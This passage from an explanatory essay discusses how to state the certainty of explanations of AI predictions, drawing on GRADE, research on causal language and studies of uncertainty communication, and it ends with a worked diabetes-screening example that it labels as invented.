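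Bjøru and colleagues warn that the ranges will not always be narrow, especially for rare events. Two causal models that fit the data can give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. For example, suppose an outcome occurs in 1% of people with a factor and 1% of people without it, and nothing confounds the two. In one model, the same 1% of people get the outcome either way. In another, 1% get it only with the factor and a different 1% only without it. For a person who had both the factor and the outcome, the first model implies that the factor certainly made no difference, and the second that it certainly did. Reporting either model's answer as "100% certain" would hide that the data fit both models.

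### How medicine grades causal evidence

Medical reviewers face the same problem when they judge whether a treatment works, and many use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, they assign the evidence one of four levels:

- High: the true effect is very likely close to the estimate.
- Moderate: it is probably close, but could be substantially different.
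- Low: it may well be substantially different.
- Very low: it probably is substantially different.

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons. Each reason has a close counterpart in explanations of predictions, although GRADE was not designed for them.

| Reason to lower the level | In medical research | In an explanation |
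|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies have flaws in their design or conduct | The analyst has not measured a likely confounder |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Equally accurate models rely on different features |
| Indirectness | The patients or treatments differ from those in question | A score for reliance stands in for an effect in the world |
| Imprecision | The interval is wide | The score changes from sample to sample |
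| Publication bias | Researchers leave disappointing results unpublished | The analyst shows only the explanations that look sensible |

Reviewers can also raise the level, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large (usually a risk ratio above 2), if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely confounders would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

In our example, evidence from records would start with a rating of low. The risk ratio of 4 could raise it to moderate if the reviewers thought no plausible confounder was strong enough to explain it. A randomised trial with the same rates could be rated high. The interval from 57 to 63 is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to lower either rating or to raise the rating for the records to match the trial's.

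*How to report E-values for meta-analyses* discusses a 2021 proposal from the GRADE Working Group to compare the E-value with the strength of a confounder that researchers have measured. This comparison would provide some of the context that critics say the E-value lacks. If the strongest measured confounder had ratios of about 2, a single unmeasured confounder with ratios of 7.5 would be surprising, although several together might have that much effect.

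GRADE requires reviewers to state why they doubt a causal claim, which a single percentage does not show. But its levels are judgements, and two careful reviewers can disagree about them. The levels also don't correspond to set frequencies, so nobody can check whether "moderate" claims turn out true as often as they should, whereas one can check whether about 80% of claims made at 80% confidence turn out true.

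## Telling people how certain an explanation is

An explanation of a prediction can be wrong in three ways. The prediction may be false, the model may not have relied on the features named, or those features may have no effect on the outcome in the world. Readers often get a single percentage and have to guess which of these possible errors it covers.

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, gave participants the example of a 76-year-old woman. The AI predicts that she is at risk of a coronary event because of her age and her high level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and it is "90% confident". The sentence contains three claims:

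- She is at risk of a coronary event. This is the prediction, and the 90% refers only to this.
- The model relied on her age and triglycerides. This is a claim about the model.
- Her triglycerides put her at risk. This is a claim about her body.

In this experiment, the 90% could not have measured how certain the reasons were. Zukerman and Maruf chose the confidence figures themselves and added features to the explanations by hand to make them similar in length, so some of the reasons may have played no part in the prediction. That is acceptable in a study of formats, but a participant who took the 90% as a rating of the reasons would have been badly misled.

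### What causal verbs claim

"Because" can explain why the model made the prediction or why the woman is at risk. A writer can remove the ambiguity by naming what changed, as in "The model raised its estimate because the triglycerides entry was high." "Drives" and "raises" are also ambiguous when their object is "risk", which can mean the model's estimate or the patient's real chance of falling ill.

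Medical journals have tried to prevent unsupported causal claims by restricting the words researchers can use. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles on risk factors, JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the New England Journal of Medicine does not allow it for observational studies. But 59 of the articles used the term "risk factor", which can mean a cause of a disease or something that merely occurs with it. Some authors discussed their risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if they are causes.

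Haber, Wieten and colleagues screened 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals for *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), and reviewers rated how strongly the wording that linked an exposure to an outcome implied causation. The most common linking word in abstracts was "associate", yet over half of the reviewers thought that "association" implied at least some causation. In 44.5% of articles, the recommended action implied a stronger causal claim than the description of the findings did. A report that avoids the word "cause" can therefore still imply causation by recommending that people change something.

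Writers avoid "cause" more carefully than they avoid its synonyms. *Watch your language*, a study of 200 observational studies in veterinary medicine, found "increases" or "decreases" in the titles or abstracts of 50, and "caused" or "consequence of" in only three. Claims can also become stronger as people pass them on. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found that 27.2% of statements in diabetes guidelines expressed a different strength of causation from the studies they cited. The most common linking word was "associated" in the studies and "benefit" in the guidelines. The paper does not treat every such change as a mistake.

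Within a single conversation, people can mistake an explanation of a prediction for a causal claim, and then for advice. For example, the software displays "blood pressure: +0.2", a nurse reads this as "your blood pressure is driving your risk", and the patient takes that to mean she should lower it.

Adding "may" or "could" to a causal claim expresses less confidence but leaves the claim causal. For example, "High triglycerides may raise your risk" still describes triglycerides as a possible cause. The verb determines what is being claimed, so writers should first choose a verb that matches the evidence, then use a qualifier to show how sure they are.

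| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model gives higher risks to patients with high triglycerides" | The model's predictions for many patients |
| "Entering a higher triglyceride value raises the predicted risk" | The same patient's data, edited and run again |
| "Patients with high triglycerides have more heart disease" | Patient records |
| "Lowering triglycerides would prevent heart disease" | A trial, or records and causal assumptions |

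### Words and ranges

Readers disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each of its probability terms a numerical range. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, and "unlikely" 0% to 33%. Defining the terms in a separate table is not enough. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers understood the terms more accurately when the range appeared next to them.

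The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, separately from the finding's likelihood. This rating depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Explanations of predictions could include both ratings, much as an effect estimate is reported with a GRADE rating. "Removing the word will probably (70% to 90%) change the answer" is more informative if the reader also learns how many tests it is based on.

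Writers who state their uncertainty seem to lose little trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. The researchers used either words or a numerical range to express uncertainty about facts on contested topics, such as immigration and climate change. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

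Earlier research was less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of environmental health risks in which about a third of participants thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis of this research found that 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty or competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. None of these experiments involved predictions or explanations by AI, but they suggest that a precise range reduces trust less than a vague warning does, which is a good reason to prefer the range.

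### Percentages, frequencies and pictures

Zukerman and Maruf compared two ways of stating confidence in a prediction. The percentage version stated only that the AI was 90% confident. The frequency version added that the AI had been right about 180 of 200 residents with the same age group, blood pressure and triglycerides as the reader. Eighty-six crowd workers each judged four predictions of heart disease. Of these, 29 saw only the percentage version, 28 saw only the frequency version, and 29 saw both.

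The first two groups rated their versions about equally. In the third group, 85 of 116 responses chose the frequency version as more helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning, and 17 chose the percentage. For deciding whether to accept the prediction, 90 chose the frequency version and 10 the percentage. But participants always saw the frequency version second, and it also contained the percentage, so they may have preferred more information. It is also odd that they found a track record helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning, since it doesn't show how the AI reached its answer.

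Frequencies have the advantage of showing how much evidence there is. If the AI was right in 180 of 200 cases, a 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 85% to 93%. If it was right in 18 of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Saying "90% confident" in both cases hides this difference. People who saw only frequencies sensibly became more willing to accept a prediction when the group had 200 cases and less willing when it had 20.

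A frequency misleads readers who are wrong about which group it refers to. In *Why not both?* (2025), people predicted whether somebody earned more than $100,000, with help from a model. Some of them saw the percentages of high earners and of low earners that the model classified correctly. The paper sometimes describes these figures as how often the model's "high" and "low" predictions are correct, which is a different quantity. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people are low earners, and the model correctly classifies 91% of them and half of the 100 high earners. It will then predict "high" for 50 high earners and 81 low earners, so its "high" predictions are correct 38% of the time, not 50%.

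The relevant group for judging how certain an explanation is consists of explanations that somebody has tested. For example, "When the tool named a word as the reason, removing the word changed the answer in 12 of 26 tests" gives the rate at which the tool's explanations passed a test. "The model was right in 180 of 200 cases" gives only the accuracy of the model's predictions, even if it appears next to the explanation on the screen.

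Pictures of uncertainty have not shown a clear advantage. The review of uncertainty research describes focus groups in which women saw a graph of the benefit of breast-cancer screening with a confidence interval. The interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information, while more-educated women generally wanted patients to see it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 196 people evaluated models that recognise handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures, and the other 100 also saw a coloured map of where the model's predictions were uncertain or easy to manipulate. People who saw the map were no more satisfied or trusting, and they seemed slightly more mistrustful, a result reported as significant although its p-value is 0.07. Some participants complained that the background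 colours were confusing.

### Showing doubt about the explanation itself

Nearly all experiments on AI and uncertainty deal with uncertainty in the prediction. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) instead studied attributions that are uncertain because the inputs are noisy. They calculated attributions for many plausible input values and displayed the spread on top of the usual attribution bar. Their second method penalized large attribution scores for uncertain inputs, so that the explanation depended less on those inputs.

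One example is a model that rates wine. The alcohol measurement could be off by 1 percentage point, so the penalty reduced its attribution from +2.5 to +1.3. The attribution for vinegar taint, which was also uncertain, shrank from −1.2 to −0.5. The more reliable measurements of sulphates and sulphur dioxide got larger attributions.

In interviews and a controlled experiment, showing people how uncertain an explanation was improved their understanding and trust, but it slowed them down and did not improve their decisions overall. Hiding the uncertainty increased trust, confidence and decision quality, which should worry anyone who favours openness.

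Even so, suppression is risky if the explanation is meant to describe what the model relied on. If the model gives alcohol a large weight, a score of +1.3 understates this, and a reader who wants to challenge the rating will look at the wrong inputs. Wang and colleagues found that suppression improved faithfulness on average across the readings that noise might have produced, but it can still make an explanation less faithful for the reading the model received. Their design told users about the suppression and let them switch back to the original scores, as any real product should. They also tried training the model to depend less on uncertain inputs, which seems the better choice because the smaller score then correctly describes the new model.

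### Liking, trusting and deciding

An explanation that people like may not increase their trust in the model, and more trust may not improve their decisions. An experiment that measures one of these outcomes is therefore weak evidence about the others.

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI. When people saw how uncertain the AI's predictions were, they were modestly more satisfied with it but relied on it less. Reliance fell more when the uncertainty was attributed to randomness in the data than when it was attributed to gaps in what the model had learned. A company that surveyed only satisfaction would miss the drop in reliance.

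Reliance can also increase for reasons largely unrelated to understanding. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated Dutch house prices. They saw the model's prediction with no explanation, with attribution scores, with one changed version of the house that would have a lower predicted price, or with a range of such changes. These ranges contain feature values, such as garden sizes, and do not show how certain the prediction or the explanation is.

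People who saw ranges estimated prices better than people who saw no explanation, and later chose more often to let the AI answer for them. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, though they conclude that ranges are superior to the others. The ranges also did not help people predict what the AI would say about a new house, which tests understanding more directly. Since the AI's estimates were generally better than the participants' own, people could have improved just by following it more closely. The experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so it cannot show whether people would have trusted a bad model just as readily.

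*Why not both?* found that explanations clearly improved people's understanding of the model. Its 112 participants (120 according to the abstract) saw the model's prediction alone, the prediction with its probability, both of these with the success rates described above, or all of this with Shapley-based explanations. The probabilities and success rates applied to the prediction, and participants weren't told how certain the explanations were. Of the people who saw explanations, 64.3% could name the feature that mattered most for a given person's prediction, while nobody in the other groups could. They were also better at working out which changes would alter a prediction. But explanations did not make participants' own predictions more accurate or help them recognise the model's mistakes. Only two questions per person directly tested whether they recognised mistakes, so the study could have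 missed a modest improvement.

Language-model answers contain many claims. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested where in the answer to show uncertainty. 192 people, in four groups of 48, answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each supporting or opposing argument, one saw a score for each word, and one saw no scores.

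| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

Scores for words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for arguments made them check less. The differences in accuracy were not significant. The scores concerned the answer and the truth of its arguments, so even a perfect score for an argument would not show that the argument produced the answer. The word scores also have the weakness that they come from the probability that the model would generate each word. That probability can be low simply because several synonyms would have fitted, and it can be very high for a false name.

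Detailed explanations may be more useful when the AI is unsure. In Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people used an AI assistant to diagnose simulated spacecraft faults. They performed worse when its diagnosis was uncertain, but in those cases numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications helped them more than verbal likelihoods. Participants saw the numbers and justifications together, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped.

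### Whether hedging helps

In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues reported that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" improved accuracy, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. This is evidence against the objection that hedges might make people distrust everything equally, which would lower trust without helping them find errors. Writers who make this objection sometimes cite the same experiment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes it as finding that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, which differs from what Kim and colleagues reported.

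Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment gives it more support. An AI had to pick out and place puzzle pieces from a human partner's descriptions, and 210 people judged recordings of its moves from the partner's point of view. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. The uncertainty was about whether the AI had chosen the right piece, not about an explanation.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
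|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

The hedges in the third row worked well, but the researchers had used the right answers to place them. Those in the fourth row were based on the AI's own uncertainty. Of the moves they flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so they were hardly better than hedges placed at random. People accepted 49% of the correct moves that had these hedges, compared with 87% of the same moves without hedges. They accepted the AI's unhedged errors slightly more often than before, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as a sign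 of confidence.

Most of the AI's moves were wrong, so someone who rejected every move would have been right 64% of the time. This makes any message that raises suspicion look more helpful than it is. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted moves at the same rates, they would have made the right decision in about 68% of cases with the original message and 58% with the AI's own hedges. Badly placed hedges could harm users of a good model more than users of a poor one.

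The precise description in the second row of the table included no statement of doubt, but it let people compare the piece the AI had chosen with the one they wanted. This supports the reply that specific information can guide checking where a general warning cannot.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a prediction's uncertainty by dividing it among the features. One model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer, and just over half of the uncertainty (0.48 of 0.916) came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that the entry was too crude and that one would have to know how much the man smoked, which a doctor could ask him. However, the score measures how poorly a network reconstructs an important entry from its own compressed version of the data, so it does not establish the oncologist's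 interpretation that the entry lacks detail.

The user test had only five medical experts, who each judged nine predictions about blood cells. Even when shown an overall uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Then seeing which parts of the image had made the model uncertain tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four cases confidence rose because the highlighted areas matched the expert's own doubts. There was no comparison group, and five people are too few to show how doctors in general would respond.

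Stating a specific doubt does not always lead readers to check it. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a score for each argument searched the web less, perhaps because the scores made the arguments look as if they had already been checked. Anyone who states a doubt should therefore also tell readers what to do about it.

Editing a model's input can show which claims about what it relied on are wrong. It is then possible to mark only those claims as doubtful, or to remove them before anyone reads the explanation.

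### Writing the statement

The following procedure puts these findings together. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Write the prediction, the claim about reliance and the claim about the world as separate sentences. If nobody has tested one of them, either leave it out or state that nobody has tested it.
2. Choose a verb that fits the evidence for each claim, and make the model the subject when the claim is about the model.
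3. Describe the test, including which entry changed, from what to what, and how the prediction responded.
4. Give a range and name the source of variation it covers. If you use a word such as "likely", put the numbers next to it.
5. Vary the main assumptions one at a time, and report the one that changes the conclusion most.
6. Name an observation that would change the conclusion, preferably one that the reader can make.
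7. Ask somebody who has not seen the analysis what they would do after reading the statement. If they would act on a claim you have not made, rewrite it.

The patient who ate breakfast before her glucose test shows how much this can change. Her reading was 140 after a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate, which we can take as grams. The ideal model gave her a 2% probability of diabetes, and the marginal Shapley value of her breakfast was −0.39. An overclaiming explanation might read:

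> The AI is 98% confident that this patient does not have diabetes. The main reason is her large breakfast, which lowered her risk by 39 percentage points.

Both numbers were calculated correctly. But a reader may think the 98% applies to the reason as well as the prediction, and "lowered her risk" describes a score for a model input as if it were an effect on the patient. The patient might therefore reasonably decide to keep eating large breakfasts.

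To write a better version, we first need a range. If she misjudged her breakfast by up to 10 grams, the same formula gives probabilities from 0.5% to 11%. We also need to know which assumption matters most. If 30% of patients had diabetes instead of 15%, her probability would rise only from 2% to 5%. But the model also assumes that food raises her glucose as much as it does other people's. If each gram raised it by 0.3 instead of 0.4, her probability would be 57%, so this is the assumption to report. An accurate explanation could then read:

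> The model estimates a 2% chance that this patient has diabetes. About 2 in 100 patients with the same glucose reading and the same breakfast have it. Her reading of 140 would normally suggest diabetes, but she had eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate, which also raises glucose. To test how much the model relied on breakfast, the clinic changed only that entry, from 100 grams to an average 60, and the estimate rose from 2% to 93%. If she misjudged her breakfast by up to 10 grams, the estimate could be anywhere from less than 1% to 11%. The most important assumption is that food raises her glucose as much as it does other people's. If the effect were a quarter smaller, the estimate would be about 57%. The clinic did not test whether breakfast affects diabetes, so this result is no reason to eat more or less. A second test before breakfast would be a good check, and a reading above about 114 would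 make diabetes more likely than not.

The last figure combines the two readings on the assumption that their errors are independent. These figures all come from the invented example and are not medical advice.

Many screens have no room for four paragraphs. A short version should keep the assumption and the check, even if it has to drop the range: "The model estimates a 2% chance of diabetes, assuming that her large breakfast explains her high glucose reading. Repeating the test before breakfast would check this."
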